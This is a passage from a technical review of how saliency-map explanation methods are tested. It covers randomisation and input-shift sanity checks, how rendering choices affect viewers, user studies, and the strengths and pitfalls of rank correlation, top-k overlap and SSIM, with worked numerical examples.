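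A good method's map should change in this test but stay exactly the same in the shift test. Both tests depend on a person or a metric to detect whether two maps differ.

The gradient map and the Grad-CAM map both changed when the weights did. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer to highlight coarse regions. The guided backpropagation map hardly changed, and neither did the map from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Guided backpropagation also gave virtually indistinguishable maps of an X-ray for a network trained to estimate children's bone age and for the same network with random weights.

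For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the result depended on how the maps were compared. In the pictures, which showed absolute values, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomised. The rank correlation of the absolute scores also stayed high, as did two measures of visual similarity. But the rank correlation of the signed scores dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, because the signs had become arbitrary even though the magnitudes still followed the image.

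Adebayo and colleagues describe this as a conflict between visual perception and numerical ranking, and conclude that looking at the maps is not enough. More accurately, the visual judgments matched three of the four numerical measures. Viewers missed the change of sign, and those three measures were not sensitive to it either, so replacing visual inspection with a numerical measure helps only if that measure is sensitive to the change that matters.

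They found the same thing when they shuffled the training labels instead of changing the weights. Their network memorised more than 95 per cent of the random labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Its integrated-gradients maps had different signs from those of a properly trained network, but the digit was still clearly visible. An analyst could easily have mistaken them for legitimate explanations.

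One of the NIPS reviewers attributed the persistent outline to the special role of zero in methods that multiply by the input. On MNIST, zero is the empty background, so the digit remains visible whatever the slopes are. The reviewer considered this special role the main reason to avoid such methods, because black in a photograph should not be treated differently from grey or white.

### How rendering hides or creates a difference

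Software has to turn a saliency map's signed numbers into colours before anyone can look at it. The software may drop the signs, cut off extreme values and stretch what remains to fill the available range, and each of these steps can change how a viewer judges the map.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, raised this issue in *A Note about*, a reply to a workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). The workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, had reported that random networks produce explanations similar to those of trained ones, both to the eye and by rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly repeated the randomisation on MNIST with integrated gradients and blamed the result on taking absolute values of the scores. They drew positive and negative scores in separate colour channels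 instead. As the weights became random, parts of a handwritten 8 then switched from positive to negative, and the scores broke into disjointed pieces that no longer followed whole pen strokes.

Averaged over 50 digits, the rank correlation was close to 1 with absolute values but fell to zero with signed scores. It was high with absolute values mainly because nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image is black, and a black pixel always scores zero when the baseline is black. These shared zeros raise the correlation whatever the networks do. Two vectors of random positive numbers, for example, have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their entries are set to zero.

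When Sundararajan and Taly kept the absolute values but left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. The remaining correlation comes from the image itself, since each score is still multiplied by the pixel's value. Multiplying a digit by two different sets of random numbers gives an average correlation of 0.424 between the two products.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which replaced the workshop paper, therefore reports both signed and absolute correlations. Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the workshop paper had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy, not that they had shown it to be trustworthy. They also said more work was needed on how viewers interpret the differences.

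Their own pictures also lost information, as they acknowledge, because they stretched each map so that its lowest score became 0 and its highest 255. The sum of the integrated-gradients scores approached zero as the network became random, but the picture stayed as bright as before. Adebayo and colleagues, who scaled their maps to between −1 and 1, argued that losing the sum would not affect how people perceive the pictures. That may be true of a single picture, but losing the sum is a problem when the question is whether two maps are the same.

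In the shift test, taking absolute values and scaling can together hide a complete failure. Suppose a two-tone image has dark pixels of 0.25 and light pixels of 0.75. Shifting it by −0.375 changes these values to −0.125 and 0.375. The gradients stay the same, so gradient × input halves the size of every score and reverses the sign of the dark pixels' scores. If the software takes absolute values and divides each map by its own maximum, the two displayed maps are identical. A viewer would pass the method even though every nonzero score had changed.

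Scaling can also make equal scores look different. Suppose the scores of a map range from −1 to 3, and a shift at a single pixel lowers that pixel's score to −3. If each map is scaled so that its lowest score is black and its highest is white, a score of zero appears at a quarter of full brightness before the shift and at half afterwards. The whole background turns lighter although only one score has changed. Drawing both maps on the same scale, with zero in a fixed colour, prevents this.

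Clipping usually caps extreme scores so that a few bright pixels don't make the rest of the map invisible. If the software clips the top 1 per cent of a 28 × 28 digit, the seven or eight strongest pixels all get the same brightness. A shift could double their scores without changing the picture, even though a user would look at these pixels first.

*Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) reports that the choice of colours can also strongly affect how similar two maps look to people. Its maps predict where people look in a picture, so the finding may not apply exactly to explanations of a classifier. Participants mostly judged similarity by how much the strongest and weakest regions overlapped, and would presumably pay less attention to a faint pattern at intermediate levels. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) describes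 a related effect in which a map with a few concentrated scores appears in high contrast on a fixed colour scale.

It is less clear whether rendering affects how well people use a map in practice. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies and found only two that varied the rendering alone. In one, radiologists diagnosed bone fractures more accurately with finely detailed maps than with coarse ones, and more accurately with an ordinary heatmap than with one that used red and blue for "fracture" and "no fracture". However, the finer detail helped only the more experienced radiologists, and the choice of colours mattered only for the less experienced ones. The other study found no difference between heatmaps and blurring. Neither study had people judge whether a map had changed.

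### What people can read from a saliency map

In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to make 32 comparisons each between LRP maps from pairs of face-recognition networks. They had trained one network on a balanced set of synthetic faces, and the other two on sets in which either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front.

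When the biased network had seen dark-skinned faces only from the front, participants chose the fair network 52.8 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. When it had seen light-skinned faces only from the front, they chose the biased network 58.1 per cent of the time (p = 0.005). Their confidence was not a reliable guide to which network was fair. The participants may well have noticed that the maps differed and drawn the wrong conclusion, so the result is better evidence of how people interpret a difference than of whether they can detect one.

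*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an older experiment with two of the methods from the shift test, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Fifty people looked at maps for networks trained on pictures with captions and judged whether the picture or the caption had mattered more to the network. They were right 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and they were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

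In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how wrong an explanation has to be before it affects people. They simulated a classifier and its data, so they knew which part of each time series determined the classifier's answer. Two hundred people saw heatmaps that overlapped this part by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, with about 50 at each level. After 20 practice trials with feedback, each person predicted the classifier's answer in 20 more.

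Participants' predictions were less accurate with heatmaps that were 70 or 55 per cent correct than with fully correct ones, but no worse at 55 per cent than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only some participants did much better than chance. Baer and colleagues chose time series so that participants could not rely on recognising objects, which makes the study more relevant to the audio case than most. For the shift test, the study suggests that a moderate error in a heatmap may not change what people do with it, although no participant saw two versions of the same heatmap side by side.

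People also seem to overlook the changes that the model randomisation test produces. In one experiment that Müller reviews, participants used saliency maps to evaluate faulty image classifiers. The maps helped when a classifier relied on a misleading feature such as the background, but not when the experimenters had replaced some of its weights with random ones. Participants then tended to ignore the maps and go by the classifier's labels. In another study she cites, people estimated ages from photographs of faces equally well with normal and distorted maps.

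A map unrelated to the model can do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which 1,150 participants learned to predict a classifier's decisions. Some saw explanations, some saw none, and some saw maps computed from the image alone. It reports that participants with the image-only maps predicted worse than those with no explanation. An edge detector's output is also computed from the image alone.

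People can easily answer simple questions about clear maps, however. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) reports a study in which 200 participants had to say which of two objects in an image a heatmap pointed to. One heatmap, which neatly covered the target, served as an attention check, and 98 per cent answered it correctly. People have more difficulty when they must infer from a heatmap what the model does.

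Many studies instead measure which map people prefer. *SACX* presents a method for explaining why a classifier did not choose a different class, and 45 participants preferred its maps to Grad-CAM's in 63.9 per cent of trials on average. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated gradient maps for sufficiency and trust. Such judgements can't replace a test of the maps' accuracy.

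Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared ratings, accuracy and mathematical scores in one experiment with 166 people. Each person saw maps from guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM or LIME, which alters parts of an image and measures how the output changes. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the three methods. Grad-CAM was the most useful for judging how well the classifier performed, but guided backpropagation had the best mathematical scores, so the best method depended on the measure.

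### How often researchers judge by example

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues surveyed how researchers evaluate new explanation methods. They collected 606 papers from twelve leading computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020, of which 312 introduced an explanation method. One in three of these relied only on anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look convincing, and one in five included a study with users.

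*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a much lower figure for human evaluation, 0.7 per cent. Its denominator is everything that a broad keyword search of a literature database found, whereas Nauta and colleagues looked at papers that introduce methods at selective conferences. The later study checked for human evaluation only in papers whose keywords suggested human involvement, so it may have missed some that did test people. By either count, most authors who publish a saliency map have not checked how readers interpret it.

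The habit has continued in applied work. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that papers on detecting AI-generated images typically print a few maps as illustration. A reader can't tell from these whether a map is informative or merely highlights where a picture's subject usually is. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, treats it as established that visual inspection cannot show whether a map is faithful to the model.

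Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues also relied on examples, but one clear counterexample is enough to prove that a method is not input invariant, and their picture of a cat is one. Matching pictures cannot prove that a method will always pass, however many there are. The evidence for that is the algebra, and the pictures only confirm that the software does what the algebra predicts.

### What looking still does well

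Müller found that saliency maps helped most consistently when people looked for bugs or biases in a model. Developers told interviewers that the maps helped them notice when a model used an unreasonable part of the image. In experiments, the maps also made participants more likely to report a bias and less likely to recommend a biased model for sale. But some experts stopped looking for faults once they had found an apparent one in a few examples.

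One of the NIPS reviewers caught a probable software error just by looking at three pictures and knowing how they should be related. A Guided Grad-CAM map is the product of a Grad-CAM map and a guided-backpropagation map, but the Guided Grad-CAM maps in the submitted paper looked exactly like the guided-backpropagation maps beside them. In one image, Grad-CAM gave the top left corner a weight of zero, so the product should have been zero there too, but it was not.

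A single similarity score can fail to reflect a pattern that is obvious in a picture. Suppose a shift adds a small cross of 20 pixels to the map of a 28 × 28 digit. These pixels have the lowest scores before the shift and the highest afterwards, while the other pixels keep their order. Anyone would see the cross, but Spearman's rank correlation between the two maps is still 0.85. It would be the same if the 20 pixels were scattered at random, because the calculation does not use pixel positions.

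Plotting the difference between the two maps makes such a pattern easier to find, because the viewer no longer has to compare two similar pictures from memory. Any structure in the difference is a sign of failure. For gradient × input, the difference is m ⊙ ∇f₁(x), so the digit cancels and only the shift remains, weighted by the gradient.

A program can sort these pictures first when there are thousands of them, too many for a person to inspect. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) discusses SpRAy, a technique that groups the saliency maps of many images by similarity. SpRAy can reveal model strategies that would be hard or impossible to find by examining heatmaps one at a time, particularly when it uses maps from deeper layers, which people can't read as pictures. If the difference maps from the shift test were grouped in the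 same way, the experimenter would need to look at only a few typical maps from each group.

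## How rank correlation replaces the visual comparison

A rank correlation reduces the comparison of two saliency maps to one number. It measures how closely the order of the features matches between the maps, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. A program can compute it for thousands of images, and also for audio and text.

*Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the Quantus library, argues for numerical evaluation partly because people are questionable judges of explanations, but it warns that numerical results can depend heavily on a metric's settings. This applies to rank correlation too. In the five-pixel example below, the score for one method on one image ranges from −0.9 to 1, depending on the shift and on whether the experimenter drops the signs.

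Zhou and colleagues brought rank correlation to the shift test but do not say which version they used. For their randomisation measure, they specify Spearman's (ρ), which Adebayo and colleagues had also used.

### The procedure

The steps below combine the compensated network of Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues with Spearman's ρ, and add checks on whether the experiment itself worked.

1. Build the compensated network. Copy the trained network and subtract w·m from each first-layer bias, which cancels the shift m.
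2. Confirm that the outputs are equal. Run the original network on x and the compensated network on x + m for every test image, and compare the raw class scores. They should differ only by rounding error.
3. Compute both maps. Explain the same class in both networks with the same random seed and the same number of integration steps. State the rule for the baseline, such as "always zero", "the lowest value in the dataset" or "the original baseline plus m". Keep the signed scores as they are before any software scales, clips or colours them.
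4. Rank the features in each map. The lowest score gets rank 1, and features with equal scores share the average of their ranks.
5. Compute ρ for each image separately.
6. Report the spread of ρ over the images, including the median and the lowest value.
7. Report two controls next to it: ρ for the raw gradient, which must be 1, and ρ for maps of unrelated images.

Step 2 uses raw class scores because probabilities can hide an error. Suppose one class leads all the others by 20 points in the original network and by 15 in a badly compensated copy. Both networks give that class a probability of 1.0000, although the cancellation has failed. Comparing accuracy is an even weaker check, since two networks can be equally accurate but have different scores on every image.

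A method that passes the test can appear to fail if the two runs use different random seeds. Suppose SmoothGrad averages the plain gradient over 50 noisy copies of the input, and a pixel's gradient varies three times as much from copy to copy as the smoothed scores vary from pixel to pixel. If both kinds of variation are normally distributed, two runs on the same network have a ρ of about 0.84 even without a shift. An experimenter who cannot fix the seed should therefore run the original network twice and use the resulting ρ, instead of 1, as the score to match.

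The spread of scores across images matters because an average of 0.5 is ambiguous. Every image may have scored about 0.5, or half may have scored 1 and half 0, in which case the method fails only on some kinds of image.

### What the controls catch

The raw gradient is the positive control because its two maps are equal under any constant shift. If their rank correlation is clearly below 1, the problem is in the experiment, not the saliency method. For example, the bias may not fully cancel the shift, or dropout, which switches off random units during training, may still be on.

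The gradient would also score 1 if the experimenter forgot to apply the shift, since the two networks and the two inputs would then be the same. Running gradient × input as well can catch this mistake, because a correct shift changes its scores by exactly m ⊙ ∇f₁(x), which a program can check pixel by pixel.

The negative control compares the original network's map of one image with the compensated network's map of a different image. Each method needs its own negative control, because the correlation can be far from zero even for unrelated images. Handwritten digits are centered in the frame, so maps of two different digits are often similar near the border. In a linear model, the gradient is the same for every image, so its negative control is 1. If a method's negative control is 0.55, a score of 0.6 is very little evidence that its explanations survive the shift.

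### Spearman's formula and a five-pixel example

For n features without ties, let dᵢ be the difference between the ranks of feature i in the two maps. Then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

With ties this formula is no longer exact. Two features that tie for ranks 3 and 4 both get 3.5, and ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks:

ρ = Σ (pᵢ − r̄)(qᵢ − r̄) / √( Σ (pᵢ − r̄)² × Σ (qᵢ − r̄)² )

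Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the ranks of feature i in the two maps, and r̄ = (n + 1)/2 is the average rank. The two formulas agree when there are no ties. Kendall's τ, the main alternative, is the share of feature pairs that both maps put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

For example, a linear model with five input pixels has weights (4, −3, 2, 1, −1) and bias 0. Its output for the input (0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5) is 1.8. The weights sum to 3, so subtracting 1 from every pixel lowers w·x by 3, and the compensated model needs a bias of 3. The stored input becomes (−0.9, −0.8, −0.1, −0.3, −0.5), and the output is again 1.8. The table gives the gradient × input scores.

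| Pixel | Weight | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | −3.6 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | −3 | −0.6 | 1 | 2.4 | 5 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.8 | 5 | −0.2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.7 | 4 | −0.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |

The last column sums to 32, so ρ = 1 − 192/120 = −0.6. Pixel 2 goes from the lowest score to the highest. Of the ten pairs of pixels, three keep their order and seven reverse it, so Kendall's τ is −0.4. The gradient is (4, −3, 2, 1, −1) both times, so its ρ is 1.

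If the experimenter takes absolute values before ranking, ρ for gradient × input falls to −0.9. Pixel 3's score goes from the largest in magnitude to the smallest after the shift, and pixel 1's does the reverse.

With a small shift of +0.05 and a bias of −0.15, the scores instead become (0.6, −0.75, 1.9, 0.75, −0.55). Every score has changed, but their order is the same, so ρ is 1. A ρ of 1 is therefore necessary for input invariance but not sufficient.

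Even a large shift can leave ρ at 1. For example, a model might output the average brightness of an image with pixel values from 0 to 1. Every pixel has the same positive slope, so gradient × input ranks the pixels by value. A shift of −1 makes every score negative or zero but keeps the order, so ρ is still 1, even though a user who read the signs would conclude that the pixels now lower the output.

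### Why the shift needs to be reported with the score

For a linear model under a uniform shift k, the gradient × input score of pixel i changes from wᵢxᵢ to wᵢxᵢ + kwᵢ. Two pixels with different weights swap ranks when k passes the value that makes their scores equal. In the five-pixel example, the ranking stays the same for any shift between −0.05 and 0.1. The rank correlation ρ is 0.7 for a shift of +1 and −0.6 for a shift of −1.

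As the shift grows, the added term outweighs the original scores, and the map increasingly resembles the gradient, or its negative if k is below zero. In the example, ρ settles at 0.7 for large positive shifts and at −0.7 for large negative ones. These limits depend on how the original map correlates with the gradient, and the method fails equally in both directions. A ρ of 0.7 at one shift is therefore not evidence that a method is closer to invariant than another method with a ρ of −0.6 at a different shift.

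### Ties from black pixels

Most pixels in an MNIST digit are black, and under gradient × input they all tie at zero. A shift of −1 gives them different scores, so the ties disappear from the second map but not from the first. This alone limits ρ. If a share t of the features tie at one value in one map and no features tie in the other, ρ cannot exceed approximately

√(1 − t³)

With t = 0.8, roughly the share of black pixels in a typical digit, the limit is 0.70.

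Zeros can also appear in both maps, for instance when a patterned shift changes only the pixels of the digit. With absolute values, these shared zeros sit at the bottom of both rankings and raise ρ, as Sundararajan and Taly found in the randomisation test. With signed scores, they sit between the negative and the positive pixels and hardly raise ρ if there are about as many negative pixels as positive ones.

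Some programs compute ranks by sorting the scores, which breaks ties by the pixels' position in the file. Pixels that score zero in both maps then get nearly the same ranks in both. Suppose 80 per cent of the pixels are zero in both maps, and the remaining scores are unrelated and evenly split between positive and negative. Such a program reports a ρ of about 0.51. Assigning tied pixels their average rank produces the correct value, about 0.

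Leaving out the black pixels, as Sundararajan and Taly did, would remove much of the evidence from the shift test, because those are the pixels that gain new scores. An experimenter can report ρ both with and without them, but shouldn't report only the value without them.

In the extreme case, every feature in a map ties, and ρ is undefined because its denominator is zero. This happens to gradient × input under the shift m = −x, which makes every score zero. Software usually returns "not a number" for such an image. An average that skips these images leaves out some of the worst failures.

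### Absolute values

As in the model randomisation test, ρ is worth reporting both with and without absolute values. The signed version should be the main result, because input invariance requires the whole map to stay the same, including its signs.

Taking absolute values of the scores can make the test stricter or more lenient. For the shift of +0.05 in the five-pixel example, the signed ρ is 1. Without signs, pixels 2 and 4 tie at 0.75 and pixels 1 and 5 swap ranks, which lowers ρ to 0.87. In the two-tone image described earlier, the dark pixels' scores changed sign, so the signed ρ could fall while the absolute ρ would stay at 1.

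With colour images, the experimenter must also choose whether to rank colour values or pixels. A 224 × 224 photograph has 150,528 colour values but only 50,176 pixels. Simonyan and colleagues score each pixel by the largest absolute slope among its three colours, which discards the signs before the ranking starts. An experimenter who wants the signed ρ can rank all the colour values separately, or rank the sum of each pixel's three scores.

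### Near-zero pixels

Ranks preserve the order of the scores but not the distances between them. If a pixel's score rises from 0.000001 to 0.000002, the pixel may move up a hundred ranks, which lowers ρ even though the score barely changed.

Suppose a map has 784 pixels and 600 of them have scores very close to zero. If something shuffles those 600 at random and leaves the other 184 in place, ρ falls to about

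1 − (600/784)³ = 0.55

The two maps would look the same on a screen. Reversing the order of the ten highest-scoring pixels instead still gives a ρ of 0.999996, even though a user would probably look at these pixels first.

Rounding can make pixels with almost identical scores swap ranks. The gradients of the two networks are equal in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic they can differ in the last digits. A rank correlation of 0.9999 on the positive control is therefore acceptable if the scores agree to within rounding. The experimenter can also set all scores below a small threshold to zero in both maps, which turns the shuffled pixels into ties. The experimenter then needs to report the threshold, since a high one would hide real changes.

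### The chance level

If every order of n features is equally likely, ρ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). For the 784 pixels of a digit, the standard deviation is 0.036, so about 95 per cent of pairs of unrelated maps fall between −0.07 and 0.07. For five pixels, it is 0.5. Of the 120 possible orders of five pixels, 21 give a ρ of −0.6 or lower, so two unrelated maps could easily produce the score in the example.

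Adebayo and colleagues checked the chance level of the rank correlation ρ by comparing saliency maps of 50 ImageNet pictures with random masks. The average ρ was within 0.001 of zero for the gradient, integrated gradients and gradient × input, with and without absolute values. These averages do not show how much ρ varied from picture to picture. The masks were also pure noise, whereas neighbouring pixels in a real saliency map often have similar scores.

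When neighbouring pixels have similar scores, the map contains fewer independent scores than pixels, and chance values of ρ vary more. Suppose the scores of a 28 × 28 map are constant within blocks of 4 × 4 pixels. The map has 49 distinct regions, so the standard deviation of ρ by chance is 1/√48, or 0.14, four times the value for 784 independent pixels. The standard deviation is similar for Grad-CAM maps enlarged from a 7 × 7 grid to 224 × 224 pixels, although the formula with n = 50,176 would give 0.004. The negative control uses maps of unrelated images, which are as smooth as the maps under test, so it gives a more realistic chance level than random masks do.

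Statistical software usually prints a p-value next to ρ. A low p-value is evidence that the two orders are related, but input invariance requires them to be identical. With 784 pixels, a ρ of 0.1 would count as significant, and the method would still have failed badly.

### The test in Quantus

Quantus has a stricter input-invariance test, which returns "True" if the attributions stay unchanged after the shift and the bias correction. The test works with PyTorch and TensorFlow models, and with images, tabular data and time series. The developers added it in version 0.3.3, according to the release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*.

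Zhou and colleagues cite Hedström and colleagues' work for their use of rank correlation, but the test documented in the Quantus library returns a true-or-false answer instead. Quantus does include functions for Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients, which Ecosyste.ms lists among its general utilities. To get a rank correlation for the shift test, an experimenter has to combine the bias correction in Quantus with one of these functions. If two people say they followed Quantus, one may therefore have computed a true-or-false answer and the other a correlation.

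Because Quantus tests only uniform shifts, integrated gradients with the minimum-pixel baseline should always get "True", although a checkerboard makes it fail.

Several options can also change the test's result. Quantus can take absolute values and normalise the maps; its default normalising function scales them by their maximum. Both options are off by default and should stay off for this test, because together they can make two different maps identical. A user can also supply maps that another program computed for the original data. If that program took absolute values or summed over the colours and Quantus does not, the maps will differ regardless of the shift, and even the raw gradient will fail the test.

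### Equality within a tolerance, or a graded score

Input invariance requires the two saliency maps to be equal, so the most direct test is to subtract one from the other. If the network compensates for the shift and the saliency method is deterministic, the expected difference can be calculated exactly, whether or not it is zero. Rank correlation discards much of that information.

The comparison needs a tolerance because of rounding. NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, has a function called allclose that by default accepts two numbers a and b if

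|a − b| ≤ 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁵ × |b|

According to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms, when the Quantus developers rewrote several of the library's metrics for version 0.6.0, they compared old and new results using allclose for deterministic metrics and statistical tests such as t-tests for metrics that involve chance. The same division makes sense for saliency methods, since SmoothGrad with separate seeds needs a statistical comparison, while gradient × input does not.

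A fixed tolerance can be too generous when the scores are tiny. If the explained output is a probability very close to 1, all its slopes may be smaller than 10⁻⁹. The differences between the two maps are then likely to fall below 10⁻⁸, and almost any method would pass. Dividing the largest difference by the largest score in the original map avoids this:

D = max |s₂ᵢ − s₁ᵢ| / max |s₁ᵢ|

where s₁ᵢ and s₂ᵢ are the scores of feature i before and after the shift. In the five-pixel example D is 2.2 for the shift of −1. For the shift of +0.05, where ρ is 1, D is 0.11, so the largest change is 11 per cent of the largest original score. The raw gradient shows how large D can become through rounding alone. A reasonable limit is a small multiple of that value.

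Rank correlation is more useful than a true-or-false test of equality when something other than the saliency method makes the explanations differ. This can happen when a network is retrained, or when a convolutional network's zero padding leaves part of the shift uncancelled. Nearly every method would then fail the true-or-false test. The experimenter can still use rank correlation to tell whether one method changes more than another, provided both are compared with the raw gradient's score on the same pair of networks.

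Rank correlation also separates mild failures from severe ones. In the five-pixel example, Quantus would return "False" for gradient × input under both shifts. But someone who only needs the three most important pixels would get the same three after the shift of +0.05, though not after the shift of −1. Plotting ρ against the size of the shift shows how large the shift can get before the ranking changes much, and plotting D on the same axis shows how far the scores have moved by then.

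## What comparisons of similarity measures show about rank correlation

The two main alternatives to rank correlation for comparing saliency maps are top-k overlap, which considers only the highest-scoring features, and structural similarity, which comes from research on photograph quality. Studies that compare these measures usually alter the image or the network in a way that may change which pixels matter, so nobody knows how similar the maps before and after the change should be. In the shift test with an exactly compensated network, the maps should be equal, so some objections to rank correlation are weaker there.

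### Top-k overlap and small changes to the input

Top-k overlap is the share of one map's k highest-scoring features that are also among the k highest in the other map:

|S ∩ T| / k

where S and T are the two sets of top features. Unrelated maps of n features have an average overlap of k/n. In the five-pixel example, the shift of −1 changes the top three from pixels 1, 3 and 4 to pixels 2, 3 and 5. The top-3 overlap is therefore 1/3, which is below the chance level of 3/5.

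Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used this measure and Spearman's ρ to test how much an invisible change to an image can alter its saliency map. They computed maps with the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT for 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly. Randomly raising or lowering every pixel by 8 brightness levels did not change the predicted class, but for all three methods, on average, less than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most salient pixels remained in the top 1,000. Two unrelated maps of a 224 × 224 photograph would share only about 2 per cent of these pixels by chance, so an overlap somewhat below 30 per cent can still mean that the maps are clearly related.

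Ghorbani and colleagues also searched for changes that would damage the maps as much as possible. One attack lowered the scores of the original top pixels, and another moved the map's centre of mass. The two attacks were about equally harmful by both measures, but the second changed the maps' appearance more. They report that how far the centre of mass moved matched the perceived change best. That distance would be a poor measure for the shift test, because a checkerboard spread evenly over a map hardly moves its centre of mass.

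Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the changes to the network, not the saliency methods. The gradient correctly gives the slope at each of the two inputs, and the slopes differ. In the shift test the slopes are equal, so a method's failure can't be explained this way. But an experimenter who shifts the data and forgets to correct the bias is repeating Ghorbani and colleagues' experiment with a constant instead of random noise, and learns little about the saliency method.

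Top-k overlap solves one problem with ρ. Shuffling a digit's near-zero pixels lowered ρ to 0.55 in the earlier example, but it leaves the top-100 overlap at 1. But top-k overlap can miss a faint pattern. For instance, few pixels of the cat on the black background may reach the top 100, even though anyone can see the cat.

### Displacements of one or two pixels

Suppose a map alternates between high and low scores from one pixel to the next, like a fine checkerboard. Moving the map one pixel to the right swaps the high and low scores, so ρ between the two maps is −1, apart from a small effect at the border, even though a viewer would hardly notice the change.

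In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) argue that top-k overlap and similar measures penalise such local movements too heavily. Their remedy, LENS, counts a top pixel as matched if the other map has a top pixel in a small window around it. A window of width w extends w pixels in every direction, so w = 1 gives a 3 × 3 window. For rank correlation, they first replace each score with the average over its window and then compute ρ or Kendall's τ.

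In one photograph of a flower, an attack reduced the top-1,000 overlap of the integrated-gradients maps to 0.14. Giving one map's pixels 5 × 5 windows raised the score to 0.40 or 0.62, depending on the map. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Kamath and colleagues found that the top 100 pixels overlapped by about 40 per cent, and by over 90 per cent with 3 × 3 windows. For ImageNet pictures with random noise, 7 × 7 windows raised the gradient's score from 0.38 to 0.79.

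These increases partly reflect a higher chance level. If the top 100 pixels of a digit were placed at random, their 3 × 3 windows would cover about two thirds of the image, so unrelated maps would score about 0.67 instead of 0.13. With 1,000 random pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph and 7 × 7 windows, the chance level rises from 0.02 to 0.62. The chance level is lower when the top pixels cluster, as they often do. Kamath and colleagues also propose picking top pixels that are not close together, which makes the windows overlap less and raises the chance level again.

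Kamath and colleagues also showed participants a flower with two maps, one of which came from an altered copy of the image, and 70.37 per cent of the responses agreed with LENS rather than plain top-k overlap. But they counted a response for top-k overlap only if the participant preferred the original map. They counted it for LENS if the participant said that the maps were the same, that they differed but both fitted the image, or that the altered map was better. Someone who picked a map at random would have supported LENS half the time.

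The reasons for tolerating small displacements do not apply to the shift test. If the compensated network is exact, a map that moves by one pixel is wrong, probably because of a programming error. Smoothing can also hide a real failure. Where the gradient is roughly constant, shifting the input by a checkerboard with one-pixel squares adds alternating positive and negative errors to gradient × input. A 3 × 3 average shrinks these errors to one ninth, and a 7 × 7 average to one forty-ninth. LENS makes more sense for comparing two separately trained networks, which might use neighbouring pixels for the same purpose.

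### Structural similarity and noise

Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares two maps patch by patch. For patches A and B at the same position, it is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is the average score in a patch, σ² is the variance and σ_AB is the covariance between the patches. The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. The first fraction compares the average scores, and the second compares how the scores vary within each patch. Identical patches have an SSIM of 1. Unlike ρ, SSIM depends on where the pixels are and on the size of their scores.

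In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) examined SSIM in the model randomisation test, where low similarity counts as success. They had noticed that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient methods in that test, but clearly better when tested by blurring parts of the image and checking whether the class score fell as expected from the map.

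Part of their explanation is a theorem that the expected size of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero, provided the average scores are fixed and the covariance is not negative. Independent random noise has zero covariance, so a meaningless map gets an excellent result in the randomisation test. Gradients of ReLU networks look much like noise, which helps them in this test. The same applies to rank correlation, since ρ between independent noise maps is close to zero.

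Binder and colleagues also dispute that maps should change completely when layers are randomised. They kept the layers of VGG-16 up to layer 12 and randomised the rest. If a pixel has no effect on the output of the early layers, it can't affect the output of any network built on them, so a faithful map must give it a low score both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, which has connections that bypass some layers, they found that the class scores remained correlated with the original scores after they randomised a layer. The correct similarity between the original and new maps is therefore above zero, but its value is unknown.

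The shift test does not have this second problem. Low similarity counts as a failure, so noise can make a method fail but cannot help it pass. If the compensated network is exact, a noisy gradient map does no harm, because the same noise appears in both maps. Noise lowers the score only if it differs between the two runs, as it does with separate random seeds or a retrained network.

### The same methods scored with SSIM and Spearman

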